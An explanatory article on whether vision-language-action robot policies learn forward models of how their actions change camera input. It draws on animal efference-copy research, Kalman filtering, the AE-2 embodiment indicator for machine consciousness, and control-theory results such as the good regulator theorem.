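# Whether vision-language-action robot policies contain forward models of their own actions' sensory effects

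## Forward models, inverse models and robot policies

A forward model predicts what a system will sense next if it makes a given movement. Engineers use forward models to plan and correct the movements of machines, and since 1950 researchers have argued that animals rely on something similar. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are a recent kind of neural network that controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. It is an open question whether a VLA contains a forward model that predicts how its own movements will change the next image. A robot with such a model could compare several movements before making any of them. The question also matters for research on machine consciousness, where one proposed indicator requires a model of this sort.

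### What a robot policy computes

Suppose a robot arm at a table has a camera on its wrist and the instruction "pick up the cup". At each step the robot receives an *observation*, which is the camera image and usually a reading of the joint angles, and produces an *action*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a typical action for an arm as seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the gripper and one for opening or closing it. The numbers nearly always specify where to move but not how much force to use. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a stack of conventional motor controllers, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second, then converts the target into torque, and the network gets no information about how they did so. An action in this sense is a target that the arm can fail to reach.

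The *policy* is the trained network that turns observations, and usually an instruction, into actions. It outputs a probability distribution over actions because more than one movement may be reasonable, such as when the gripper can approach the cup from the left or the right. A VLA is a policy built on a vision-language network, which was trained on internet images and text and so already links the word "cup" to the look of cups. RT-2 and OpenVLA are well-known examples.

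*Behaviour cloning* then trains the network to produce movements. People carry out the task many times, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records every image and action. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the action the person chose, by maximising the sum of log p(a | o, l) over all the recorded steps, where o is the observation, a is the action and l is the instruction.

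The recordings alternate between images and actions, so they show what followed each action. Zhu describes two training sets that can be cut from the same recordings. One pairs an observation and instruction with the action, and the other pairs an observation and action with the next observation. Behaviour cloning uses only the first, so it never scores predictions of the next image. This training objective doesn't determine what the network computes when choosing an action, and Zhu allows that good action selection may require a policy to capture some of the environment's dynamics implicitly.

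### Four distributions

Write o' for the next observation. Four conditional distributions then cover most of what robot networks learn about acting and predicting:

- The policy, p(a | o, l), gives the probability of each action, given the current observation and the instruction.
- The forward model, p(o' | o, a), gives the probability of each next observation, given the current one and a specified action.
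- The inverse dynamics model, p(a | o, o'), gives the probability of each action, given the observations before and after it.
- Passive video prediction, p(o' | o, l), gives the probability of each next observation, given the current one and the instruction, with no action specified.

The symbol o can stand for a single image or for a longer history, including past actions. A predictor is a forward model if its inputs include the action about to be taken, and Zhu uses the same criterion. Many systems predict a compressed code of the next image instead of the image itself. The code might keep the cup's position and drop the grain of the table. A known problem with this approach is that a network can predict the next code perfectly by giving every image the same code, which then carries no information about the cup.

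The chain rule of probability ties the four together. One can split the probability that the robot makes action a and then receives observation o' in two ways:

p(a, o' | o, l) = p(a | o, l) × p(o' | o, a) = p(o' | o, l) × p(a | o, o')

The first product starts with the action and then its result, and the second reverses that order. The forward model doesn't need the instruction because a 2 cm movement changes the image in the same way whatever the robot was told to do. Leaving the instruction out of the inverse dynamics model is exact only when the two images determine which action occurred. If two actions lead to the same image, the instruction can still make one of them more likely.

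The equation shows how little a policy settles by itself. One can multiply the same p(a | o, l) by any forward model at all, accurate or hopeless, and still get a consistent joint distribution. It also shows what a passive video predictor is. Sum the first product over all actions, and the action disappears:

p(o' | o, l) = Σₐ p(a | o, l) × p(o' | o, a)

Such a predictor averages over whatever the people in the recordings tended to do.

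### A cup that moves

Suppose the wrist camera moves 2 cm to the right while it faces a cup against a plain background. At the cup's distance, 1 cm of sideways motion corresponds to 20 pixels, so the cup's image should shift 40 pixels to the left if the cup stays still. The image shifts only 20 pixels because someone pushed the cup 1 cm to the right during the movement.

Before the movement, the policy gave "move 2 cm right" a high probability. It did not output a prediction of the next image that a 20-pixel shift could confirm or contradict. At the next step it will take in the new image and output another action, and it may well reach the cup.

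Suppose half of the demonstrators moved 1 cm at this point and half moved 2 cm. The passive video predictor then assigns equal probability to shifts of 20 and 40 pixels. The shift that occurred is one of these two, so the push does not register as unusual.

The inverse dynamics model receives both images, 20 pixels apart, and returns "1 cm right", which is wrong by a centimetre. An engineer could compare this answer with the command the robot sent and see from the mismatch that something had gone wrong. But the model doesn't make that comparison itself. The comparison is possible only after the second image arrives, and it shows how the two movements differ without indicating what the camera should have shown.

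The forward model takes the first image and the 2 cm command and predicts a shift of 40 pixels to the left. The observed shift was only 20 pixels to the left, and the 20-pixel difference corresponds to the cup moving 1 cm to the right. Of the four models, only this one takes the command as input and outputs an image, so only this one predicts the robot's own contribution in a form that can be subtracted from what the camera recorded.

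The remainder alone does not show its cause. It would be the same if the arm had stopped after 1 cm, or if the forward model used the wrong number of pixels per centimetre. A fixed object in view would help, because if the edge of the table shifted by the full 40 pixels, the arm did move 2 cm. A forward model therefore separates the expected effects of the command from everything else, including the effects of slipping gears in the robot itself.

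A system with both a passive video predictor and an inverse dynamics model holds the ingredients of a forward model, since rearranging the equation gives

p(o' | o, a) = p(o' | o, l) × p(a | o, o') / p(a | o, l)

For the 2 cm movement, the probability of a 40-pixel shift is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, which is right for a cup that nobody touches. The system would still have to carry out this calculation. For a 3 cm movement that no demonstrator made, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

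### Self-caused sensation in animals

Every animal that moves its eyes faces a version of the cup problem. Physiologists had long studied the reflex, in which a stimulus triggers a movement. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) started instead from the outgoing command and asked what the nervous system does with the sensation that the command causes (quoted and translated in Hoffmann, 2018). They called this self-caused sensation *reafference* and sensation with an outside cause *exafference*.

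Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known experiment used flies, and *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains its logic. When the surroundings drift to the right, a fly turns right to follow them, a reflex that keeps its view steady. When the fly voluntarily turns left, the view also drifts to the right, yet the reflex does not pull the fly back. To test whether voluntary movement simply switches the reflex off, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal direction of its visual flow. The fly circled continuously once it had started to move in either direction, whereas the rotation should have made no difference if the reflex had been off.

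The altered fly circles because its nervous system subtracts the drift it predicts from the drift it sees. If rightward drift counts as +1, a left turn in a normal fly produces +1, the nervous system predicts +1, and the difference of 0 triggers no response. In the altered fly, the same turn produces −1 while the prediction is still +1. The difference is −2, which amounts to a strong leftward drift. The fly follows this drift by turning further left, which produces more leftward drift.

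Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called the copy of the motor command that does this cancelling an *efference copy*. The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry, working independently in the same year, rotated one eye of a fish, saw similar circling, and wrote of a "corollary discharge". Fukutomi and Carlson use Sperry's term more broadly, for any movement-related signal that influences the processing of sensation, including one that blocks it altogether. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to either a copy of the command or a copy of its predicted effects. This distinction matters for robots because a policy that receives its own last command as an input has a kind of efference copy, but it has a forward model only if something turns that copy into an expected observation.

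Work on weakly electric fish produced unusually direct evidence that an animal forms such an expectation. These fish emit electric pulses, and the receptors that detect the faint fields of prey also respond to each pulse, for around 100 milliseconds. The neuroscientist Curtis Bell chemically paralysed a fish, so that its brain kept issuing the command to emit a pulse but no pulse followed, and he delivered an artificial pulse with each command. Cells in the sensory region of the brain responded strongly at first, but after several minutes of pairing their response had shrunk dramatically. When Bell then stopped the artificial pulse, the cells responded to the command alone, with a pattern close to an inverted copy of their original response. This pattern faded as the commands continued without a pulse. Fukutomi and Carlson call the pattern a "negative image" of the sensation the fish had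 come to expect. Because the fish was paralysed and no pulse occurred, feedback from its body could not have produced the response.

People also cancel touch they cause themselves, which is one reason why tickling oneself hardly works. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* reviews the evidence that prediction causes this cancellation. Touches that are easy to predict feel as strong as usual when the person doesn't move. In another experiment, participants moved one hand towards the other, and the touch on the receiving hand felt weaker even when the two hands unexpectedly failed to meet.

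### Knowing where the body is

The two main uses of a forward model are to cancel the predicted part of a sensation and to use the prediction as an estimate of what the body is doing now. Zhang and Deng estimate that visual feedback about a reaching hand lags by roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. A hand moving at half a metre a second covers 5 to 10 cm in that time, so a brain that steered by sight alone would always be correcting for where the hand had been.

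*Internal models in the cerebellum*, a 1998 review by Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, describes how prediction could fill the gap. One model predicts the arm's next state (its position and velocity) from its current state and the efference copy. *Forward models for physiological motor control*, by Miall and Wolpert, defines a forward model in the same way. A second model uses the predicted state to predict the sensory signals from the skin, muscles and joints. Together, the two models predict the sensation that a command will produce, and p(o' | o, a) covers both steps in one.

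When the real sensation arrives, it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = prediction + K × (sensed value − predicted value)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the reliability of the senses. If the command implies that the hand has moved 10 cm, the senses indicate 8 cm and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 9.5 cm. The Kalman filter chooses the best K at each moment for systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Because sensory signals arrive late, the brain should compare a signal about where the hand was 150 milliseconds ago with its prediction for that same moment. Wolpert and colleagues therefore propose that the brain also models its own delays and holds each prediction back until the matching signal arrives.

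In *An internal model for sensorimotor integration* (1995), participants moved a hand in the dark while a device pushed on it, then estimated where the hand was. Their errors changed over time as they would in a system that combines prediction with feedback, and the paper reports this as direct support for an internal model. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan simulated such estimates with a Kalman filter and concluded that only a motor system that uses both the outgoing command and the incoming sensation could fully account for the results.

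Researchers are less certain where in the brain this happens. Wolpert and colleagues favoured the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, but wrote in 1998 that direct evidence was "not yet available". Much evidence has accumulated since. For instance, people tighten their grip in step with the load that their own lifting creates, and patients with a shrunken cerebellum do this poorly and squeeze too hard. But Zhang and Deng still describe the cerebellum's function as unsettled, and adopt the forward-model account as an interpretation of the evidence.

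### Two ways of learning to move

The same 1998 review pairs the forward model with an *inverse model*, which takes a desired movement and returns the motor command that will produce it. An inverse model is therefore well suited to act as a controller, and its closest equivalent in a robot is the policy, which takes an instruction instead of a desired movement. An inverse model is hard for an animal to learn. If the hand lands 3 cm to the left of the target, the animal can sense that distance, but learning requires the error in the command to each muscle. Wolpert and colleagues spend much of their review on how the brain might translate the first kind of error into the second.

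Behaviour cloning avoids the difficulty because the recording supplies the correct command at every step. A forward model needs no such teacher in either case. Zhang and Deng, who propose adding a forward model to robots, note that the result of each action a robot carries out serves as its label a moment later.

A VLA can therefore become skilled without being trained to predict the result of a movement. Pezzulo and colleagues add that its training is largely passive, because other people select the data and the robot does not gather them by acting. Even if training did include prediction, this would restrict what a forward model could learn, because the recordings show the results of movements that demonstrators chose to make and may contain no examples of movements they avoided, such as knocking the cup over.

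## What the embodiment indicator requires

Forward models entered the debate about machine consciousness through a list of 14 properties that make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed the list in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and drew most of the properties from neuroscientific theories. The last property, AE-2, concerns embodiment. It requires a system to have a model of its output-input contingencies, which must cover "some systematic effects", and to put that model to use when it perceives or controls its movements.

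An output-input contingency is a regular way in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. For example, when a robot moves its wrist camera right, the image of a cup in view shifts left. Butlin and colleagues note that one could also call a model of these contingencies a forward model.

### Perspective and sensorimotor knowledge

One of AE-2's two main philosophical sources is Susan Hurley, who argued in 1998 that a conscious being needs a perspective on the world. In the passage that Butlin and colleagues quote, having a perspective means that what you perceive depends systematically on what you do, and that you keep track of this dependence. A creature that moves has good reason to keep track, because its view may shift when something outside moves, when it moves itself, or when something else carries it along.

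Robots face the same ambiguity. If someone wheels a robot's base to the right, its camera image shifts to the left just as it would if the robot had driven there, but the robot sent no command. A robot that predicts the effects of its commands can tell these cases apart, and so distinguishes, at least implicitly, between itself and its surroundings. On this account, making that distinction gives a moving system a point of view.

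The other source is the sensorimotor theory of the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, from 2001. The theory is based on sensorimotor contingencies, which *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) explains as the rules by which movements change what the senses receive. Some rules come from the sense organ and others from the object, such as how a cup's outline changes as one walks around it. On this theory, seeing means using practical knowledge of the rules, for example by moving one's head to get a different view. Butlin and colleagues take the theory to imply that a conscious system must learn a model of output-input contingencies and use it in perception.

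The words "some systematic effects" distinguish embodiment from agency in general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, had a model of what would follow from its moves, but its opponent's reply could change every position it received. Go has no equivalent to the way turning one's head directly shifts the whole scene.

### Why a simulated body is enough

Butlin and colleagues adopt *computational functionalism* as a working hypothesis: performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. This hypothesis makes the inner workings of AI systems relevant to whether those systems are conscious, and it restricts how anyone can state an embodiment condition.

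The natural embodiment condition, that a system's outputs actually affect its inputs, cannot be necessary for consciousness if consciousness depends only on computation. Two systems could run the same program and, by coincidence, receive exactly the same images, even though one controls a robot and the other's outputs have no effect on its inputs. They would perform the same computations, so either both would be conscious or neither would, but only the one controlling the robot would meet the condition.

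Butlin and colleagues therefore state AE-2 "narrowly", without reference to anything outside the system. The system must model how its outputs affect its inputs, but the regularities it models need not be real. They accept that such a system might, in a sense, misrepresent itself as embodied. A network that controls an avatar in a virtual world can satisfy AE-2, and moving a physical robot arm is not enough to satisfy it.

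*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also counts simulated systems as embodied, but its criterion is feedback, meaning that the system receives input through sensors and acts on its surroundings through actuators. Nearly every working robot meets this criterion, but whether a robot satisfies AE-2 depends on what its network has learned and how the network uses it.

### Perception and control, as opposed to planning

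Butlin and colleagues single out two uses of a forward model as characteristic of embodied systems. In perception, the model separates changes the system caused from those it didn't, as the efference copy does in von Holst and Mittelstaedt's flies. In motor control, it predicts a limb's position at each moment of a movement. The system can compare that prediction with sensory feedback or with its goal and adjust the movement while it is under way. This matters most for bodies with many joints, which need precise and continuous correction.

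A planner uses the same kind of model differently, to predict the outcomes of several possible actions and pick the best one. AlphaGo planned this way without a body, so Butlin and colleagues conclude that planning does not imply embodiment. They also consider it uncertain whether the learned forward models that have helped fly quadrotor drones and control other robots do anything specific to control or serve only for planning.

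The distinction is hard to apply to planners such as V-JEPA 2-AC, which predict the result of each candidate action. A robot that replans several times a second uses its forward model to steer its movements, which can fairly be called "control." Read literally, AE-2 would include a planner whose model predicts camera images. Under Butlin and colleagues' explanation, however, such planning would count only if the robot also used its predictions to interpret what it sees or to correct a movement under way. They acknowledge that applying an indicator usually takes some interpretation.

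A system that makes predictions but doesn't use them also fails to meet the indicator. A network that predicts the next video frames from the current one and the robot's action has a forward model, but Butlin and colleagues say that having one is not enough to count as using it in perception, which includes making sense of changes that the action does not explain. In the pushed-cup example, a video predictor could output the 40-pixel shift perfectly, but the system would not detect the push unless some part of it compared that prediction with the 20-pixel shift that the camera recorded.

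### A forward model for late information

Butlin and colleagues give one clear example of a system that uses a forward model in the right way. Friedrich, Golkar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules*, built a small network that controls simple simulated bodies even though its sensory input arrives late. It estimates the body's current state with a version of the Kalman filter:

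x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B a(t) + L [o(t+1−τ) − C x̂(t+1−τ)]

Here x̂ is the estimated state, such as position and velocity, a is the command, o is the observation and τ is the delay in time steps. The term A x̂(t) gives the state the body would reach without a command, and B a(t) adds the command's effect. C converts an estimated state into the observation it should produce. The bracket compares a delayed observation with the network's prediction for the same moment, as Wolpert and colleagues proposed for the brain, and L has the same role as K in their account. The network learns A, B, C and L by reducing its prediction errors.

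Suppose each command moves a hand 0.5 cm and observations arrive five steps late. The newest observation then shows the hand 2.5 cm behind its true position, and the network corrects for this by adding the expected effects of its last five commands.

A separate part of the network turns the estimate into the next command. Friedrich and colleagues trained this controller by trial and error, and it has no access to A or B. The controller never compares candidate movements, so the forward model is not used for planning.

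In a simple task with noisy observations, Friedrich and colleagues compared their network with a controller that mapped each late observation directly to a command. Their network stayed close to the best achievable performance at various delays. A model helped even without a delay, because it also filtered out noise. In a simulated reaching task with a 50-millisecond delay, the network adapted to an outside force pushing on the hand much as people had in a 1994 experiment. Switching off learning in the controller barely changed the result, so most of the adaptation came from the part that estimates the state. In a simulated flying task with a 100-millisecond delay, an agent trained without the model overshot its target and had to turn back, while the network with the model flew straight to it.

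The direct controller in the simple task saw only one late observation at a time, so its poorer performance doesn't show what a policy with a longer memory could do. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022) helps clarify what such a policy would have to compensate for. It derives the best controller for a tracking task with a delayed sensor, and that controller needs an internal loop that adjusts the late signal for actions already taken. In this task the loop multiplies by one fixed matrix, so a very small mechanism can make the prediction. A system as simple as a Kalman filter can therefore satisfy AE-2, and it need not be regarded as a serious candidate for consciousness.

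### PaLM-E, a virtual rodent and AdA

Butlin and colleagues also applied the indicator to three better-known systems, and reached no firm verdict on any of them.

PaLM-E is a language model from Google that accepts images as well as text. When connected to a robot, it wrote a plan in words, and a separate *policy unit* turned each step into movements. Butlin and colleagues found it hard to see how the complete system could have learned a model of its own effects. Its developers had trained the parts separately, so the system was never exposed to the effects of its own outputs during training. The training environments also contained little or no change from outside, so the system did not need to distinguish such changes from those it caused.

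The virtual rodent is a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a network to control it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. The network received images from a camera on the rat's head, along with joint angles and signals for touch and balance. It learned to jump over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl and tap a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried information from one step to the next, so it could use what it had just done to interpret new input. Butlin and colleagues thought this architecture was plausibly sufficient for learning the kind of model the indicator requires.

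They doubted that the tasks required such a model, because nothing in the rodent's environment changed on its own and standard movements such as running, jumping and rearing might have been enough. Merel and colleagues examined the network's activity and found that the layers nearest the output reflected fast features of the body's movement, while an earlier part reflected slower ones. These results describe the rodent's current behaviour and don't show whether the network predicted what the rodent would sense next.

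AdA, a DeepMind agent, controls a much simpler avatar in a virtual world and adapts to new tasks about as fast as people do. Its input covers several hundred past steps and includes its own actions. DeepMind trained it to predict future actions, values and rewards, where a value is an estimate of the reward still to come. Because of this training, Butlin and colleagues judged that AdA might be the most likely of the three to be embodied by their standard, even though it has no physical body.

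That judgement seems generous. AdA receives its rewards as inputs, so a prediction that some action will bring a reward does concern an output-input contingency. But this is very different from predicting how the view will shift when the avatar turns. AdA may have learned to predict that too, but its training objective gives no direct evidence either way. Butlin and colleagues similarly conclude from such cases that a system's architecture, training and behaviour may not reveal whether it relies on a learned model, in which case someone has to examine the network's internal activity.

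### What an imitator learns

PaLM-E's policy unit is the most instructive of these systems for understanding VLAs because it learned by behaviour cloning. It came from *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022), which trained a robot arm to push blocks around a table. The policy takes a short history of camera images and an instruction, and outputs where the arm should move next five times a second. Training minimised the squared difference between that output and the human operator's action. The policy's estimated success rate was 93.5% across 87,000 different instructions.

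Butlin and colleagues see the best case for embodiment here, and it depends on the image history. Suppose the instruction is to push a block east, but the images show the block moving north. A network with access to earlier images could learn to detect the error and correct its push. Human motor control may work similarly, by comparing an expected observation with the real one.

Their reply depends on the source of the network's expectation. The network can learn which sequences of images accompany progress on a task and what to output for each one, so it can detect that the present images don't fit the earlier ones, given the instruction. To detect that they don't fit its own last action, it would have to know what that action should have done, and training gave it little chance to learn this. The operator's actions appeared in training only as answers to reproduce. The computer only scored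 the network's own outputs against the recording, so they moved nothing, and the next image showed what the operator's action had caused. Butlin and colleagues conclude that the network does not learn how its outputs affect its inputs. By the same reasoning, they question whether it is an agent, since it cannot choose outputs based on the images it expects them to produce.

The remaining expectation resembles passive video prediction, which cannot distinguish a block that moved north because the arm pushed it off-centre, exactly as commanded, from a block that someone nudged. The imitation-trained policy has learned only what operators tended to do after similar images, and the same action may well be the right correction in both cases.

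Butlin and colleagues do not say that the policy unit definitely lacks embodiment, and it might be able to model the effects of its actions even though Lynch and colleagues do not feed past actions to it. The policy is deterministic, so the same images and instruction always give the same output. A network that still has the earlier images could in principle recompute its last action from them, provided that the history reached back far enough and the instruction had not changed. It could then learn from the recordings what usually follows such an action. Behaviour cloning does not directly train the network to do this, but the network could learn to do it if it helped to reproduce the operator's choices.

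The argument depends more on the training than on the particular network, so it applies to many models besides PaLM-E. According to *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025), developers typically fine-tune such models for robots on offline recordings.

### How much the indicator counts, and a stricter version

A journal version of the method appeared as *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). It retains the central idea that indicators from neuroscientific theories can inform how confident one should be that a system is conscious. The commentary *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* describes agency and embodiment as supplements to the indicators from four main theories. It also writes out what it means for an indicator to count as evidence:

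odds after finding the indicator = odds before × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

If the odds that a system is conscious were 1 to 99, and AE-2 were three times as common in conscious systems as in others, finding AE-2 in the system would raise the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI systems, since measuring it would require systems already known to be conscious or not.

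Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, propose a more demanding indicator, "mastery of sensorimotor contingencies". They intend it for people who think consciousness depends on the joint organisation of an organism and its environment. They want evidence that a system anticipates how its actions will change its sensory input, is surprised when the input doesn't change as expected, and tells things apart by practical knowledge of how they behave when handled.

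A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. In the cup example, the passive video predictor assigned the 20-pixel shift a probability of 0.5, for a surprise of 1 bit. A forward model that took the 2 cm command into account might have assigned it 0.01, for a surprise of 6.6 bits. Because the push produces far more surprise in a system that accounts for its own action, surprise is useful to test for.

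Chandaria and colleagues also drop the narrow formulation. They hold that one has to study how a system interacts with its environment, and that a simulated environment may not suffice because its constraints are only programmed parameters. The virtual rodent might then fail to meet the indicator, whatever its network had learned. Like Butlin and colleagues, they treat their indicators as evidence that raises confidence, not as necessary conditions.

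### Skill without a model

Sensorimotor theory concerns practical knowledge, and researchers in the enactive tradition, who regard perception as something a body does, have reason to resist treating that knowledge as a model. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that sensorimotor contingencies depend on which movements a body can make and how its senses are arranged, so they are not abstract mappings that can be specified without reference to a body. In the version of the enactive view that Chandaria and colleagues describe, the experience of red consists in the whole loop of surface, light, eye and movement, and no internal representation could replace that loop.

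If that is right, searching a network for forward models won't settle whether a robot has the relevant skill, because it could have the skill without a forward model, or lack it even with a perfect one. Most current robots would do badly on this view. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* points out that when an action is just a gripper position and an open-or-close command, the network has little opportunity to exploit the particular body it controls.

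One reply from robotics is that contingencies give structure to the relation between movement and sensation, a structure that predictive models can capture. *Grounding Perception* (2018) makes this argument and develops methods for robots to discover contingencies for themselves. Butlin and colleagues also allow that the model might exist only implicitly, in the activity of a recurrent network.

This reply is not enough by itself, because equations can describe a planet's orbit without the planet containing any equations. Hurley's argument supports AE-2 better. To tell its own movement from a shove, a system has to use information about its command to interpret what it senses, unless another sense can settle the question. Whatever does this links actions to expected sensations, and it is reasonable to call it a model even if it looks nothing like a simulator. Chandaria and colleagues also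 look for anticipation and surprise when they write for people who locate experience in the loop, and it is hard to see how a system could be surprised without having expected something. But someone who rejects computational functionalism altogether has no reason to accept the narrow formulation, and may think a forward model is little evidence about consciousness.

### Four questions for any policy

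For a given robot policy, AE-2 and the explanation behind it come down to four questions:

1. Does the prediction depend on the system's own action? One can hold the observation fixed and change the action. If the predicted observation stays the same even for actions with different effects, the system is not using a forward model, however realistic its predicted frames are.

2. Does it concern systematic sensory effects? A forecast of reward or of success at the task is not enough. The prediction has to cover something like the shift of the image when the wrist camera moves, though a compressed code will do if it preserves that shift.

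3. Does the system use the prediction at run time? Developers can train a network to predict the future and then discard that output when the robot acts. The training may still have left something useful in the network, but showing this takes separate evidence.

4. Does the system use it for perception or motor control, and not only for planning? Choosing the action with the best predicted result is planning. For a clear yes, the system must compare the predicted effect of the action it is carrying out with its goal or with what it then senses, and the difference must change its estimate of what is happening or the way it continues to move.

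## Theoretical arguments that skilled control implies a model

Behaviour cloning does not train a policy to predict the effects of its actions, but a policy may have to learn this to become skilled. Since 1970 researchers have tried to prove claims of this kind about controllers in general. A proof that covered VLAs would show that they contain forward models without anyone having to examine a VLA. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model and that a robot can act intelligently without an internal copy of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites RT-2 and PaLM-E among the systems whose success seemed to support Brooks.

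### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system. Each event s and response r together produce an outcome z. The events occur with fixed probabilities, and the regulator chooses its responses according to a rule p(r | s). Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h that assigns one response h(s) to each event.

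The proof first shows that an optimal regulator's responses to the same event must all lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, making the one with the more common outcome slightly more likely would make the outcomes less evenly spread. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. The regulator can therefore always use the same response to a given event without doing any worse.

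Suppose a cup stands on the left or right of a table, and a robot reaches left or right. A robot that always reaches to the cup's side always grasps it, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Its rule, left for left and right for right, is the mapping h, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. This rule is a deterministic policy and predicts nothing. A robot that always reaches to the wrong side always misses, so the entropy is also zero and the robot is equally optimal by this measure. Richens and colleagues point out that h can even be constant, giving every event the same response.

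Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complex. A robot that picks at random between two equally good grips would be such a regulator. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem does not quite prove the claim in its title. By "model", the theorem means only a fixed mapping from inputs to responses. A VLA that always gives the same response to the same input already has such a mapping, so applying the theorem to it reveals nothing new.

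### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more demanding result, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed for linear systems in the 1970s. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates it for systems of almost any kind. A controller steers a machine, called the plant, while an outside system, the exosystem, produces the signal to be tracked or the disturbance to be cancelled. Wonham makes four assumptions:

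- Stability: from any starting state, the whole system settles into a motion that the exosystem drives.
- Perfect regulation: the error is then exactly zero.
- Error feedback: outside information reaches the controller only when there is an error.
- Detectability: the controller's states reflect the exosystem's states while regulation is perfect.

The controller therefore contains a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no outside information but must keep producing the right signal, so it has to generate that signal itself. Wonham also argues for a second version, which assumes that regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change and derives error feedback instead of assuming it.

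Suppose a load makes a robot's gripper sag by 4 cm, and the controller applies an upward correction u, leaving an error of 4 − u. If the correction is always three times the error, the gripper settles 1 cm too low. If the controller instead adds half of the current error to its correction at each step, the correction runs 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and approaches 4, where it stays without further input. Engineers call this an integrator, and Wonham gives it as a familiar example of the principle. The integrator models the load only in that its stored number stays constant, as the load does. If the load swung back and forth, the controller would need an oscillation of its own.

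However, the internal model principle concerns sensory changes that the robot's own actions do not cause. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the modelled environment receives no input from the controller or the plant. In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's terms, the controller needs a model of what causes exafference, whereas a forward model predicts reafference, the sensory changes caused by the robot's own actions.

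VLAs don't meet the assumptions anyway. The policy keeps receiving camera images whether or not there is an error, and its control is far from perfect. If the policy outputs small changes in gripper position, whatever sums those changes already acts as an integrator, and it may well be outside the network.

### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues' theorem is much more relevant to the question. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s' | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s'. They assume that the agent observes the state completely, so this is the same as the forward model p(o' | o, a).

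They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

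The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve. One can then compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof works by questioning the policy, and a robot with two states is enough to show how. A cup is either on the table or in the gripper. "Grasp" moves it from the table to the gripper with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it there. "Release" always puts it back on the table. The robot starts with the cup in its gripper, and an observer who does not know the figure of 0.7 offers it a choice of two goals:

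- start with "grasp", then succeed in at most k of ten attempts to grasp the cup from the table
- start with "release", then succeed in more than k of the ten attempts

The first action does not affect the ten attempts. It only commits the robot to one of two bets on its own success rate. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
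|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | release |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | release |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | grasp |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | grasp |

The observer raises k one step at a time and records only the robot's first action, without watching any attempts. An optimal robot switches from "release" to "grasp" at k = 7, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues' estimate is then (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true value of 0.7.

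The estimate is less precise for a less competent robot. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can range from 0.55 to 0.75.

Longer goals make the estimate more precise again. With 100 attempts, the same robot must switch between 68 and 72, which puts the estimate between 0.675 and 0.715. The estimate improves because the typical spread in the number of successes grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, while the estimate divides by the number of attempts. Each attempt adds two subgoals, so the depth has risen from 21 to 201. The theorem's general bound is looser, and guarantees errors below about 0.20 at depth 21 and 0.06 at depth 201. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an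 accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception, so a robot of limited competence need not have learned how often a cup breaks.

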